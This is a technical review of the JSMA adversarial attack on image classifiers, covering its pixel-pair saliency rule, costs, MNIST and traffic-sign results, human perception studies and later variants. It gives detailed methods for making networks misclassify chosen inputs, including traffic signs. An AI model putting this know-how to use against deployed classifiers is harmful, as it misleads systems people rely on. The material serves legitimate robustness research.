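The first pixel strongly raises the target class's output but also slightly raises the outputs of the other classes. The second strongly lowers the other classes' outputs but also slightly lowers the target's. The strong effects outweigh the slight ones, so changing both pixels together raises the target's output and lowers the others.

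The pair score assumes that the two pixels' effects add up, as they would in a linear network. It does not measure whether changing one pixel alters the effect of the other. To measure this, the attacker would need to compute second derivatives or run the network on each altered image.

Pairs can also fail the conditions. In the toy classifier, the two inputs together have an α of 3 and a β of 4 for target C. Papernot and colleagues mention larger groups as an option, which would give more chances to meet the conditions, but the number of combinations grows quickly with group size. An MNIST image has about 80 million groups of three pixels.

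### The full algorithm

The version for MNIST takes an image, a target class, a step size θ and a maximum distortion Υ, which is the percentage of pixels that the attack may change. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Put all 784 pixels in a search set and compute the maximum number of steps, 784 × Υ / 200, rounded down. The divisor is 200 because Υ is a percentage and each step changes two pixels.
2. Stop if the network assigns the target class, if the attack has used all its steps, or if the search set is empty.
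3. Compute the Jacobian for the current image.
4. Score every pair of pixels in the search set and select the best.
5. Add θ to both pixels.
6. Remove each of the two from the search set if its value is now 0 or 1.
7. Return to step 2.

Of the three stopping conditions, only reaching the target class counts as success. In their main experiments, Papernot and colleagues set Υ to 14.5%, which allows 56 steps and therefore 112 changed pixels. The cap is meant to keep the digit recognisable to people.

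They set θ to +1 for the increasing attack and −1 for the decreasing one. A single step therefore turns any pixel fully white or fully black, and the attack immediately removes that pixel from the search set. Smaller steps required more changed pixels. Wiyatno and Xu also found this with a variant of the attack on MNIST. With steps of 0.1 and a limit of 0.5 on the change to any pixel, the average number of changed pixels rose from 14.9 to 31.5, while the average L2 length fell from 3.04 to 1.71.

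The search set may still contain pixels when no pair in it qualifies, and Papernot and colleagues give no stopping condition for this case. Wiyatno and Xu add one to their variant. The CleverHans code takes the largest entry in its table of scores without checking that it is above zero, so it can change pixels that don't satisfy the rule.

CleverHans also differs from the published algorithm in other small ways. When an attack increases pixel values, it excludes pixels that start out white, which can't be brightened further. It also stops when fewer than two pixels remain, and it removes each chosen pixel from the search after one change, whatever the step size θ. This removal has no effect when θ is 1. When θ is 0.1, the published algorithm can return to a pixel until it turns white, while CleverHans changes it only once, by a tenth.

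Papernot and colleagues describe the procedure as a "best-first heuristic search without backtracking". *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) also lists the JSMA among the greedy methods. The attack changes the pair of pixels that looks best at each step and never restores a pixel to its original value, even if later changes make the earlier one unnecessary. It also doesn't check whether a change helped, so it keeps changes that lower the target's score.

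Recomputing the Jacobian after every step partly makes up for this, because the slopes shift as other inputs change. Each new Jacobian reflects all the changes made so far, but not later ones.

The rule can also waste pixels when the gradients are exact. Take a linear network with two classes in which the source class leads the target by 8. The attacker can brighten either of two pairs:

| Pair | Rise in target's logit | Fall in source's logit | Lead closed | JSMA score |
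|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 1 | 9 | 8 |
| Second | 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 |

The first pair would change the label in one step, but the JSMA picks the second because its product is higher, and then has to change at least one more pair. When the attack succeeds, the number of pixels it changed is therefore only an upper limit on the number needed.

The score also does not depend on how much a pixel's value can change. Pixels with values of 0.9 and 0 get the same score if their derivatives are equal, although the first can increase by only 0.1. This matters less on MNIST than on photographs, because most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, and an attack that excludes white pixels from its candidates chooses mainly among dark ones.

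### Logits or probabilities

Papernot and colleagues define the saliency maps with the network's output probabilities, but their implementation uses the logits. Carlini and Wagner call the logit version JSMA-Z and the probability version JSMA-F. Papernot's group told them it had switched to probabilities when testing defensive distillation, a defence that nearly eliminates the gradients of the softmax output.

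On probabilities, the two conditions in the saliency map become one. Because the probabilities add up to 1, their derivatives with respect to pixel i add up to 0:

∂p₁/∂xᵢ + ∂p₂/∂xᵢ + … + ∂pₘ/∂xᵢ = 0

The target's derivative is αᵢ and the others add up to βᵢ, so βᵢ = −αᵢ. Whenever αᵢ is positive, βᵢ is negative, and the second test can never reject a pixel that has passed the first. The score becomes

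−αᵢ × βᵢ = αᵢ²

Because the probabilities sum to 1, the other classes add no information to the score. For a pair, the score is (αₚ + α_q)², which is largest for the two pixels with the highest derivatives of the target's probability. Sorting the pixels once finds these two, so searching over pairs is unnecessary. Logits have no fixed total, so α and β can vary independently and the pair search is useful. Papernot and colleagues briefly note that raising the target's output does not imply that the others fall, because the logits do not sum to 1.

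This algebra bears on *Some question about computing the adversarial saliency map in JSMA attack*, a GitHub discussion in which a user asked why the JSMA in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, another library, still worked. That version ranks features by the target's gradient alone. In the user's tests on an intrusion detection system, the attack had cut accuracy from 90% to 20%. A maintainer suggested that the missing terms might often be small. If the classifier outputs probabilities, leaving them out doesn't change the ranking for an increasing attack.

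The main reason that Papernot and colleagues give for using logits is a different one. The softmax, they argue, introduces extreme derivative values that make the saliency map less accurate. The formula for the derivative shows where those values come from:

∂pₜ/∂xᵢ = pₜ × (∂zₜ/∂xᵢ − the average of ∂zⱼ/∂xᵢ over all classes j, weighted by pⱼ)

The factor pₜ can be tiny. For three sample digits that Papernot and colleagues show, every wrong class had a probability below one in a million. But at any step pₜ is the same for every pixel, so it shrinks all the derivatives by the same proportion and leaves their order unchanged. A tiny pₜ causes problems when the numbers become so small that the computer rounds them to zero, as often happens with defensive distillation.

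The part in brackets arguably suits the attacker's goal better than the logit rule. When the network is confident in the source class s, the weighted average is close to ∂zₛ/∂xᵢ, so the bracket measures how fast the target's logit gains on the source's, which it has to overtake. The logit rule gives all the other classes equal weight, including those with almost no probability. Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*, note that a pixel can pass both of the JSMA's tests on logits and still lower the target's probability. This happens in the earlier example, with slopes of 1, 2 and −4, if the target, source and third class have probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The weighted average slope is then 0.1 + 1.6 − 0.4 = 1.3, which is more than the target's slope of 1, so the target's probability falls.

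Adding the same quantity to every logit doesn't change the probabilities or the label, but it can change the JSMA's choice when the attack uses logits. Subtracting 1.5x₂ from each logit of the toy classifier turns the slopes in x₂ from 0, 1 and 2 into −1.5, −0.5 and 0.5. For target C, α is now 0.5 and β is −2, so x₂ qualifies with a score of 1, whereas it scored zero on the original logits. When the attack uses probabilities, x₂ scores about 0.09 both before and after the subtraction and x₁ scores zero, so the attack picks x₂, the input that works.

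Papernot and colleagues report better results with logits than with probabilities but give no figures for the comparison. In later tests on MNIST, the attack changed fewer pixels with probabilities. On a network without an effective defence, Wiyatno and Xu needed an average of 17.9 changed pixels with probabilities and 52.0 with logits when they took the easiest target for each image. Carlini and Wagner found a smaller difference, with probabilities needing 17 pixels and logits 20 for the easiest target, and 45 and 56 for a random one.

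The two groups got opposite results on CIFAR-10. In Wiyatno and Xu's tests, the logit version needed 2.7 times as many changes as the probability version for the easiest target. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, the probability version needed a quarter more changes than the logit version for the easiest target and 1.9 times as many for a random one. The groups used different networks, and neither paper explains why their results differ. Probabilities are therefore not always the better choice, but these results give little support to the view that logits generally produce more accurate saliency maps.

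### Counting the pairs

An image with M features has M × (M − 1) / 2 distinct pairs. On colour images the JSMA treats each colour value as a feature, so a pair may be the red value of one pixel and the blue value of another, or two values from the same pixel.

| Image | Features | Distinct pairs |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 306,936 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 4,717,056 |
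| ImageNet, 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | 1.1 × 10¹⁰ |
| ImageNet, 299 × 299, colour | 268,203 | 3.6 × 10¹⁰ |

These counts are for the first step. With a θ of 1, the search set shrinks by two at each step, but that saves little. An MNIST attack that uses all 56 steps scores about 15 million pairs, and on a large photograph the saving is negligible. *Adversarial-Playground* (2017) reports that the pair search is the slowest part of the attack.

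Carlini and Wagner put the work at 2³⁶ operations per step, or about 6.9 × 10¹⁰, for the larger ImageNet size. That is roughly the square of the number of features, which counts each pair twice. The CleverHans code also counts each pair twice, because it fills a square table with a row and a column for every feature. At four bytes per entry, one such table for a 299 by 299 colour image takes about 290 gigabytes. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *FastJSMA* that the original attack runs out of memory on ImageNet.

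Gao and colleagues say that the computation in each step grows in proportion to M² × N, where N is the number of classes, partly because each class needs a separate backward pass. An efficient implementation can avoid multiplying M² by N. CleverHans first adds up the other classes' derivatives for each pixel, which takes about M × N operations, and then combines the totals in pairs, which takes about M² more.

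The attack can also use fewer backward passes. Its rule needs only the target's derivatives and the sum of the other classes' derivatives, which equals the derivative of the sum of their logits. One backward pass from the target's logit and another from the sum of the remaining logits therefore give every α and β, regardless of the number of classes, so the JSMA never needs the full Jacobian. The logit version is impractical on large images because of the search over pixel pairs.

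Carlini and Wagner recorded the JSMA as failing on every ImageNet image because of this pair search. They say that its success rate "falls off dramatically" without the search. They never ran the full pair rule on those images, so their 0% success rate reflects a limit on computation. They also marked JSMA-F as failing, but that variant could have avoided the limit. Its best pair is always the two pixel values with the highest derivatives of the target's probability, which can be found with one backward pass and a sort.

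## What the attack achieved on handwritten digits

Papernot and colleagues ran all their image experiments in 2015 on MNIST, whose images are small enough for the full search over pixel pairs. Their network was a simplified version of LeNet, a 1990s design for reading handwritten digits. It had two convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, followed by a layer of 500 neurons and ten outputs. It labelled 99.41% of the MNIST test images correctly.

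The first experiment used ten digits, one from each class. Each digit was attacked towards the nine other labels, with no limit on the number of changed pixels. All 90 attacks succeeded, changing between 2 pixels (0.26% of the image) and 108 pixels (13.78%).

When the attack started from a completely black image, the network still assigned the intended label for every digit. A person can clearly recognise the digit in four of the resulting images (0, 2, 3 and 5), so the pixels that sway this network overlap with the strokes that people look for. This overlap matters when judging whether an altered digit still belongs to its original class, because labelling a recognisable 3 as a 3 is hardly a mistake.

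### 270,000 attempts

For the main experiment, Papernot and colleagues took 10,000 images from each of the training, validation and test sets and attacked every image towards all nine wrong labels. The attack brightened pixels two at a time, up to the cap of 112. They chose this cap after finding that higher ones barely raised the success rate.

| Source images | Attempts | Success rate | Pixels changed, all attempts | Pixels changed, successes only |
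|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 90,000 | 97.05% | 4.45% | 4.03% |
| Validation | 90,000 | 97.19% | 4.41% | 4.01% |
| Test | 90,000 | 97.05% | 4.45% | 4.03% |
| All | 270,000 | 97.10% | 4.44% | 4.02% |

Successful attacks changed about 32 of the 784 pixels on average, which took about 16 steps. The attack succeeded as often on training images as on test images. Each attack took less than a second.

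Darkening pixels worked less well, succeeding in 64.7% of 9,000 attempts. The successful images had 3.62% of their pixels changed on average. Papernot and colleagues suggest that removing pixels leaves the network less information to classify the image. That could explain why a network becomes less confident about a digit, but this attack succeeds only if the network outputs one particular wrong label. A simpler explanation is that most pixels in an MNIST image are already dark, so an attacker who can only darken pixels can erase parts of a digit but cannot draw anything new. The lower average does not show that darkening needs fewer changes, because it excludes the third of attempts that failed.

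### Which digits were hard to leave and hard to reach

The success rate varied with both the source class and the target class. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning*, ran the JSMA on a different MNIST network with a cap of 15%, and found a different pattern:

| | Papernot and colleagues | Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest to leave | 1, 7, 9 | 1, 6, 9 |
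| Hardest to leave | 0, 2, 8 | 2, 3 |
| Easiest to reach | 0, 8, 9 | 2, 3, 8 |
| Hardest to reach | 1, 7 | 0, 6 |

Results for source classes were roughly similar on the two networks, but results for target classes differed sharply. The digit 0 was among the easiest targets on the first network, while fewer than 1% of attacks reached it on the second.

Papernot and colleagues tracked the class probabilities during the attacks to find out why some class pairs were harder than others. The harder pairs needed more changed pixels to leave the source class, but about the same number after that to reach the target. The researchers connect this with the network's greater confidence in some source classes. Confidence cannot explain the whole pattern, because it would make a source class hard to leave for every target, while 1 was a difficult target from most sources. A 1 may be hard to reach because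 the attack only brightens pixels, so it cannot remove the extra strokes of a digit like 8. But this does not explain why 0 was nearly unreachable on the second network.

The ranking also changes with training. When Wei and colleagues trained their network for one pass through the data, the easiest target was 8. After ten passes the easiest were 2, 3 and 8, and after thirty they were 2, 4 and 5. *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space* (2021) reports that results also varied by network for attacks that change one pixel of a CIFAR-10 image. Truck images were hard to move to another class on two of its three networks, and car images were on the third. The class that was hard to move other images into was different for each network. Vulnerable classes therefore have to be measured separately for each trained network.

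### Measuring hardness

A success rate depends on the cap, so Papernot and colleagues defined a measure that combines results from several caps. Let ε(s, t, τ) be the average share of pixels changed when the attack moves images from source class s to target class t with success rate τ. The hardness of the pair is the area under the curve of ε against τ:

H(s, t) = ∫ ε(s, t, τ) dτ

In practice, the researcher runs the attack with K different caps. Cap k gives a success rate τₖ and an average distortion εₖ, and the trapezoidal rule approximates the area by joining these points with straight lines:

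H(s, t) ≈ the sum, for k from 1 to K − 1, of (τₖ₊₁ − τₖ) × (εₖ₊₁ + εₖ) / 2

Papernot and colleagues used nine caps from 0.3% to 38.3%, or roughly 2 to 300 pixels, with 9,000 attempts at each. The following calculation uses invented figures for two class pairs and three caps:

| | Success rates | Pixels changed | Hardness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 10%, 50%, 90% | 1%, 3%, 5% | 0.4 × 2 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.4 |
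| Second pair | 5%, 20%, 40% | 2%, 6%, 10% | 0.15 × 4 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.2 |

The second pair gets the lower hardness score, although its attacks change twice as many pixels and fail more often at every cap. Its curve ends at a success rate of 40%, so the formula adds nothing for the 60% of images that the attack never converts. Scores are therefore comparable only between pairs that reach similar success rates. Pairs probably did reach roughly similar rates on the 2015 network, where nearly all attacks succeeded with 112 pixels and the largest cap allowed 300. On the network of Wei and colleagues, the formula could give low hardness scores to the nearly impossible targets.

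### Predicting hardness without an attack

Hardness requires thousands of attacks, and a defender would rather know in advance which images are vulnerable. Papernot and colleagues therefore proposed the adversarial distance, which needs only the first saliency map. For an image x with M pixels and a target class t:

A(x, t) = 1 − (number of pixels with a score above zero) / M

A distance near 1 means that few pixels pass the JSMA's tests, which should make the target hard to reach. In the experiments, the distance was based on pairs of pixels instead of single ones. The chart of average distances for each class pair, computed over a sample of 1,000 images, resembled the chart of hardness. This supports the measure as a rough guide to which class pairs are hard on that network. The paper reports no correlation between the two charts, and no test of whether the distance predicts how many pixels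 must change in a particular image.

The distance may not reliably measure how hard an image is to attack, because it counts useful pixels but ignores how useful they are. An image with 300 pixels that score barely above zero has a distance of 0.62, while one with ten highly effective pixels has a distance of 0.99, even if changing two of them is enough. When computed from logits, the distance is also sensitive, like the JSMA, to shifts in the logits that leave every label unchanged.

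The robustness score for a whole network F is the smallest distance over a large set of images and all their targets:

R(F) = min A(x, t)

Because the score is a minimum, one unusual image can determine it. Papernot and colleagues mention the average as an alternative. Either version would give a perfect score of 1 to a network whose gradients are zero at all the tested images, even if changing a few pixels by a large amount would fool the network. The score reflects how many pixels the JSMA's first map identifies as useful to change, and it sets no lower limit on the number an attacker must change.

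### What people saw

If people also read an altered 3 as an 8, the image would be a poor example of a network's mistake. Papernot and colleagues therefore recruited 349 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them whether each image was a digit and, if so, which one.

| Images | Judged to be a digit | Correct digit named |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 97.4% | 95.3% |
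| Below 14.29% of pixels changed | 95% | 90% |
| Above 14.29% of pixels changed | – | 71% |

The first row comes from 74 people and 222 images, and the other two from 184 people and 1,707 images. The threshold of 14.29% is 112 of 784 pixels, the most that the attack could change in the main experiment. The paper's chart also divides images at this point, with about 44 to 112 changed pixels in one group and all higher counts in the next. The results therefore do not show where recognition fails, which could be well above 112 pixels.

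A further test, with 203 people and 5,355 images, varied the strength of each change. When pixels changed by at most 0.7 on the scale from 0 to 1, people named the digits about as well as in the originals. With full-strength changes, they were right 90% of the time when the attack brightened pixels and 90.5% when it darkened them, although Papernot and colleagues had the impression that darkening was harder to see.

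The participant numbers are slightly puzzling. The three groups add up to 461 people. The paper describes each person seeing three images, but at that rate the second group would have seen only 552. Some people presumably did the task several times, so the answers are not fully independent.

Even so, the study gives reasonable evidence that most altered digits stay readable. Papernot and colleagues also write that humans "cannot perceive the perturbation", but their questions did not test this. A person can easily name a digit covered in white specks, and nobody asked participants to say whether an image looked altered or to compare it with the original.

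Other evidence suggests that the specks are visible. In *Towards Imperceptible and Robust Adversarial Example Attacks against Neural Networks*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2018) compared four attacks and judged the JSMA's images the most conspicuous, with changed pixels "easily detected by human eyes". They explain that people notice changes most readily on a uniform background, and an MNIST digit has a large one. They based their judgement on example images and their own distance formula, and did not run a study of viewers. Papernot and colleagues themselves found that the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels was always higher in the altered digits than in the originals, so a simple program could have detected them.

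In *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues had participants gradually strengthen a change to a photograph until it looked just different from the original. When the change affected a single red value, participants gave up without seeing a difference in about half the trials. Sen and colleagues point out that people may notice a change long before it alters the category they would choose. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) reports that whether people notice a change depends on its strength as well as the number of pixels changed. If only the number mattered, the threshold for noticing would be the same at any strength.

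Changing only a few pixels does not guarantee that a digit stays readable. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (2018), Sharif, Bauer and Reiter altered about 4% of the pixels in MNIST digits to mislead people as well as the network, and people named the original digit only 3% of the time. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues automated a similar attack on human readers. At least 70% of the readers agreed on a new digit in 55 of 100 images, and the successful attacks changed 26 pixels on average. One example turns a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. Unaltered digits can also differ in few pixels. Goodfellow's *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) shows a 3 and a 7 from MNIST that differ in only 63.

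Changing 112 pixels, the most the JSMA allows, is therefore enough to turn one digit into another, and the network's new label would then be correct. The JSMA picks pixels for their effect on the network, and the 90% recognition rate indicates that it seldom changed the digit for people. But the 97.1% success rate includes every image that received the target label, whether or not people could still read the original digit. If the 90% rate also held for the successful images, about 87% of all attempts would have produced an image that people read correctly but the network misread.

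### Training on adversarial examples

Papernot and colleagues also tried a simple defence. They added 18,000 adversarial examples to the training data, trained a new network and attacked it 9,000 times. The attack's success rate fell by 7.2%, and the average number of pixels it changed rose by 37.5%.

Papernot and colleagues do not say whether the 7.2% fall is relative or in percentage points, but either way the success rate drops from 97.1% to about 90%. The 37.5% rise takes the average number of changed pixels from 32 to about 43, still far below the cap. The defence thus stopped few attacks and made the attacker change about a dozen more pixels per image. They call the analysis preliminary and do not report how accurately the new network labelled ordinary digits.

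### Beyond one network

The 2015 experiments show that changing a few dozen pixels can make a network with 99% accuracy output almost any chosen wrong digit, and that people can usually still read the altered image. The 97% success rate was measured on only one network. When Combey and colleagues ran the JSMA on MNIST test images, it succeeded 87.3% of the time and changed 44.6 pixels on average. They stress that this does not contradict the earlier result on LeNet. Wei and colleagues report success rates that average only about 26% over the 90 class pairs. They describe both the single-pixel and the pair version of the attack, and the stricter single-pixel rule could explain part of the gap if they used it for these results.

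Models other than LeNet were also vulnerable. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) still considered the dataset "far from being solved" for adversarial robustness, after years of work on defences. Tramèr and colleagues warned that MNIST "can be a poor choice" for studying adversarial examples, but used it because no other image task had substantially robust models to test.

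Papernot and colleagues saw no reason why their method should do worse on larger networks. The attack also works on small colour photographs. Combey and colleagues found a success rate of 84.9% on CIFAR-10 test images, with 46 of 3,072 colour values changed.

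## Faster and less strict saliency rules

The JSMA requires a target class and a fixed direction of change, and when it uses logits it must search all pairs of features. Later variants still use a saliency map but drop one or more of these requirements or change how the map weighs the derivatives.

### Dropping the target and the direction

An attacker who will accept any error doesn't need a target class. The non-targeted JSMA of Wiyatno and Xu scores pixels by how much they hurt the source class. For a pair of pixels, let α be the sum of the two derivatives of the source class's output, and β the same sum for all the other classes' outputs. The attack brightens the pair with the largest value of

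−α × β, where α < 0 and β > 0

and stops as soon as the network outputs any other label. The original attack uses the same two conditions for darkening pixels, but applies them to the target class.

When computed from probabilities, the score again reduces to α², so the attack brightens the two pixels that lower the source class's probability fastest. It pursues misclassification by reducing the model's confidence in the source class.

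The maximal JSMA, from the same paper, also drops the fixed direction. At each step it scores every pair for every class, including the source class, and accepts any pair whose α and β have opposite signs. If the best score belongs to a wrong class, the attack brightens or darkens both pixels together, whichever raises the model's output for that class. If it belongs to the source class, the attack moves both pixels in whichever direction lowers that class's output. The class with the best score can change from one step to the next.

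Wiyatno and Xu ran the attacks on every test image that their networks classified correctly, with no limit on the number of steps. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing in the MNIST format. The table gives the average number of changes for attacks on probabilities. Each of these attacks succeeded on at least 99.9% of images.

| Attack | MNIST (pixels) | Fashion-MNIST (pixels) | CIFAR-10 (colour values) |
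|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, brightening | 16.9 | 17.0 | 15.0 |
| Targeted, darkening | 18.5 | 31.1 | 16.6 |
| Non-targeted, brightening | 17.6 | 18.8 | 17.5 |
| Non-targeted, darkening | 19.7 | 33.2 | 19.6 |
| Maximal | 14.9 | 18.7 | 17.4 |

The targeted rows show the easiest of the nine wrong classes for each image, which an attacker can find only by running nine attacks. The non-targeted attack comes within three changes of that result in a single run. The maximal attack needs the fewest changes on MNIST but not on the other two datasets. It has more options at each step, but because it chooses greedily, it doesn't necessarily finish sooner.

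Dropping the target helps much more when the attack uses logits. On an MNIST network without an effective defence, the brightening attack changed 52.0 pixels with a target and 20.0 without one. This is probably because the source class's derivative is a separate factor in the non-targeted score but only one of nine terms in a sum in the targeted score. Against defensive distillation, the probability versions fooled the MNIST network on 0.1% of images, while every logit version succeeded on at least 98.7%.

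Not all attack libraries offer a non-targeted version of the JSMA. If the user names no target, CleverHans picks one at random, and adversarial-attacks-pytorch picks the next class in numerical order, wrapping around after ten classes. A comment in the latter's code states that the JSMA cannot run untargeted attacks. A researcher who leaves the target blank in either library still runs a targeted attack, which will usually look weaker than a non-targeted one.

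### Weighting classes by their probability

Combey and colleagues start from a different weakness, which is that the JSMA gives equal weight to the logits of all the non-target classes. In their example, a network gives class 1 a probability of 0.5, class 2 a probability of 0.49, class 3 a probability of 0.01 and every other class 0, and the attacker wants the network to choose class 2. Only class 1 is more probable than the target, but the JSMA gives just as much weight to class 3, which has almost no probability to lose, and to the remaining classes, which have none.

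Adding invented slopes for two pixels to a four-class version of this example shows how the rule can go wrong:

| | Class 1 (source) | Class 2 (target) | Class 3 | Class 4 | JSMA score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pixel | 2 | 1 | 0 | −6 | 4 | 0 |
| Second pixel | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The JSMA picks the first pixel because brightening it sharply lowers the logit of class 4, which is irrelevant. If the slopes stay constant, brightening that pixel by 0.1 increases class 1's lead over class 2 from 0.02 to 0.12, whereas brightening the second pixel by 0.1 puts class 2 ahead by 0.18.

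The weighted JSMA (WJSMA) multiplies each competing class's derivative by that class's probability. For pixel i and target t:

- αᵢ = ∂zₜ/∂xᵢ
- βᵢ = the sum of pₖ × ∂zₖ/∂xᵢ over all classes k other than t

The score is αᵢ × |βᵢ| if αᵢ is positive and βᵢ is negative, and zero otherwise. The pair version adds the values for two pixels first, and Combey and colleagues found that it worked better than the single-pixel version. They derive the weights from the derivative of the log-probability:

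∂ log pₜ/∂xᵢ = (1 − pₜ) × αᵢ − βᵢ

If αᵢ is positive and βᵢ is negative, both terms raise the result, so a small enough increase in the pixel's value raises the target's probability. The JSMA's unweighted conditions don't guarantee this.

The weighted conditions are still stricter than necessary. In the toy classifier from the start of this account, raising x₂ moves the label from A to C. For target C, α is 2 and β is 0.42 × 0 + 0.33 × 1 = 0.33. The weighted rule rejects x₂ because β is positive, even though raising x₂ increases the log-probability of C at a rate of 0.75 × 2 − 0.33 = 1.17.

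The Taylor JSMA (TJSMA) adds a second correction, for how far a pixel can still move. It multiplies pixel i's contributions to both α and β by 1 − xᵢ, the distance to full brightness. Slope times distance is the first-order Taylor estimate of how much a logit will change if the pixel turns white. Both factors of the score shrink, so a pixel at 0.9 gets a hundredth of the score of a black pixel with the same slopes, although its estimated effect is a tenth as large. The estimate also assumes that the slope stays constant until the pixel is white. A lemma in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* shows that such first-order predictions can fail for full pixel changes.

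### Results on digits, objects and traffic signs

Combey and colleagues attacked every correctly classified test image, targeting each of the nine wrong classes. Each attack could brighten at most 112 pixels on MNIST or 112 colour values on CIFAR-10. The counts below are averages over successful attacks.

| Attack | MNIST success | MNIST pixels changed | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 colour values changed |
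|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 87.34% | 44.63 | 84.91% | 46.13 |
| Weighted | 96.98% | 38.10 | 94.99% | 38.82 |
| Taylor | 98.68% | 35.50 | 96.96% | 37.45 |

The averages probably understate the improvement, because the new attacks also succeed on images that the JSMA fails to convert. The size of the gain depends on the network. On a second MNIST network, which had a test accuracy of 98.94% compared with 99.49% for the first, the JSMA succeeded on 96.7% of attempts, while both new attacks succeeded on more than 99.5%.

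The JSMA still changes fewer pixels than the new attacks for some images. The average difference in those cases is less than ten pixels, compared with more than 17 when the JSMA changes more.

Fewer steps also mean less computing time. Attacking 1,000 MNIST images one at a time took 3,964 seconds with the JSMA and 2,797 with the Taylor version. In a batch of 1,000, all three attacks took about 250 seconds, because the batch runs until its slowest image finishes. An optimisation attack by Carlini and Wagner changed only about 25 colour values on average in a test on 100 CIFAR-10 images, but it took around an hour and a half per image to attack all nine targets, compared with 100 seconds for the new attacks.

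A more effective attack did not always produce better training data for a defence. Combey and colleagues trained three new MNIST networks, each with 20,000 extra adversarial examples from one of the attacks. The Taylor attack succeeded on 92.0% of attempts against the network trained on weighted JSMA examples, compared with 85.1% against the one trained on ordinary JSMA examples.

Both corrections also work without a target. The non-targeted versions select pixels that lower the source class's logit and raise the probability-weighted sum of the other classes' logits, so more probable classes count for more. Combey and colleagues tested them on the first 1,000 test images of GTSRB, which contains 32 × 32 colour photographs of traffic signs in 43 classes, again changing at most 112 colour values per image.

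| Attack | Success | Colour values changed | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-targeted JSMA | 91.35% | 20.66 | 3,604 |
| Non-targeted weighted | 95.31% | 17.63 | 760 |
| Non-targeted Taylor | 96.87% | 15.86 | 660 |
| Maximal JSMA | 98.44% | 18.99 | 7,470 |
| Maximal weighted | 99.37% | 15.52 | 6,302 |
| Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack | 97.81% | 13.56 | 260,751 |

The rule alone can't explain the nearly fivefold difference in time between the first two rows. If failed attempts use all 56 steps, then based on these figures the non-targeted JSMA averages about 14 steps per image and the weighted version about 11. The rest of the gap may come from the code, since Combey and colleagues had to reimplement the older attack.

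### Weighted logits or plain probabilities

Running the JSMA on probabilities also prevents irrelevant classes from distorting the score. That version ranks pixels by the derivative of pₜ, which gives the same order as the derivative of log pₜ, from which Combey and colleagues derive their weights. Their targeted experiments compare the weighted rule only with the logit version of the JSMA, so they do not show whether it beats the probability version.

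Another of their experiments does allow a comparison, though only for non-targeted attacks. They trained a substitute network to imitate a traffic-sign classifier, then attacked the substitute with full access, changing an exact share of the colour values. The success rates on the substitute were:

| Share of colour values changed | JSMA, logits | JSMA, probabilities | Weighted, logits | Taylor, logits |
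|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65.9% | 75.3% | 75.4% | 78.6% |
| 2% | 81.2% | 88.6% | 89.4% | 93.1% |
| 3% | 88.5% | 94.4% | 95.5% | 97.7% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 98.5% | 98.7% | 99.9% |

Switching from logits to probabilities helped almost as much as adding the weights. The Taylor attack did better than either, which suggests that accounting for the remaining room is a separate improvement. Its advantage carried over to the real classifier. With 5% of the values changed, the Taylor attack on logits fooled it on 77.9% of images, compared with 71.9% for the non-targeted JSMA.

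### Where the computing time goes

The weighted and Taylor attacks still search over pairs, and Combey and colleagues acknowledge that these attacks don't scale to large images. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the JSMA's computation to the full Jacobian, although the JSMA's rule needs only two backward passes. Two passes are also enough for the weighted rule if the second differentiates the sum of pₖ × zₖ with the probabilities held constant. The maximal attack on logits needs every row of the Jacobian because it scores each class separately.

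Timings from Gao and colleagues give a rough estimate of the wasted time. Their non-targeted JSMA took 11,769 microseconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 61,166 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Images in both datasets are the same size and so have the same number of pixel pairs, which means the extra time must come mainly from the extra classes. If each class adds an equal amount, one class takes about 550 microseconds and everything else, including the pair search, takes about 6,300. With two backward passes per step, the attack would choose the same pixels in about 7,400 microseconds on either dataset, which is 37% less time on CIFAR-10 and 88% less on CIFAR-100. The pair search would then probably be the slowest part.

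The pair search also causes the memory failure on ImageNet. For a 224 × 224 colour photograph, the table of pair scores takes about 91 gigabytes, but the graphics card in these tests had 24. The full Jacobian takes only 0.6 gigabytes.

### FastJSMA

FastJSMA, an untargeted attack that Gao and colleagues published in October 2025, uses neither the full Jacobian nor the pair search. It uses two lists of desired outputs, called virtual labels. Let fᵢ be the network's current output for class i, let s be the source class, let N be the number of classes, and let a be one candidate for the new label.

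| Class | First virtual label | Second virtual label |
|---|---|---|
| Source s | fₛ − 1 | fₛ − 1 |
| Candidate a | fₐ + √N | fₐ + 1 |
| Any other class i | fᵢ | fᵢ + 1 |

A loss measures how far the actual outputs are from each virtual label. Its gradient with respect to the image is g⁻ for the first label, which mainly suppresses the source class, and g⁺ for the second, which also raises all the others. The attack divides each gradient by the average size of its entries and combines them:

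G = N × g⁻ / mean|g⁻| + g⁺ / mean|g⁺|

It then discards weak entries and changes the pixels with the strongest ones, one per step.

The attack runs with one candidate class at a time, starting with the most probable, and stops at the first success. If every candidate fails, it runs once more without a candidate class. The standard number of candidates is √N, but Gao and colleagues allowed ten on CIFAR-10, enough to cover all nine wrong classes.

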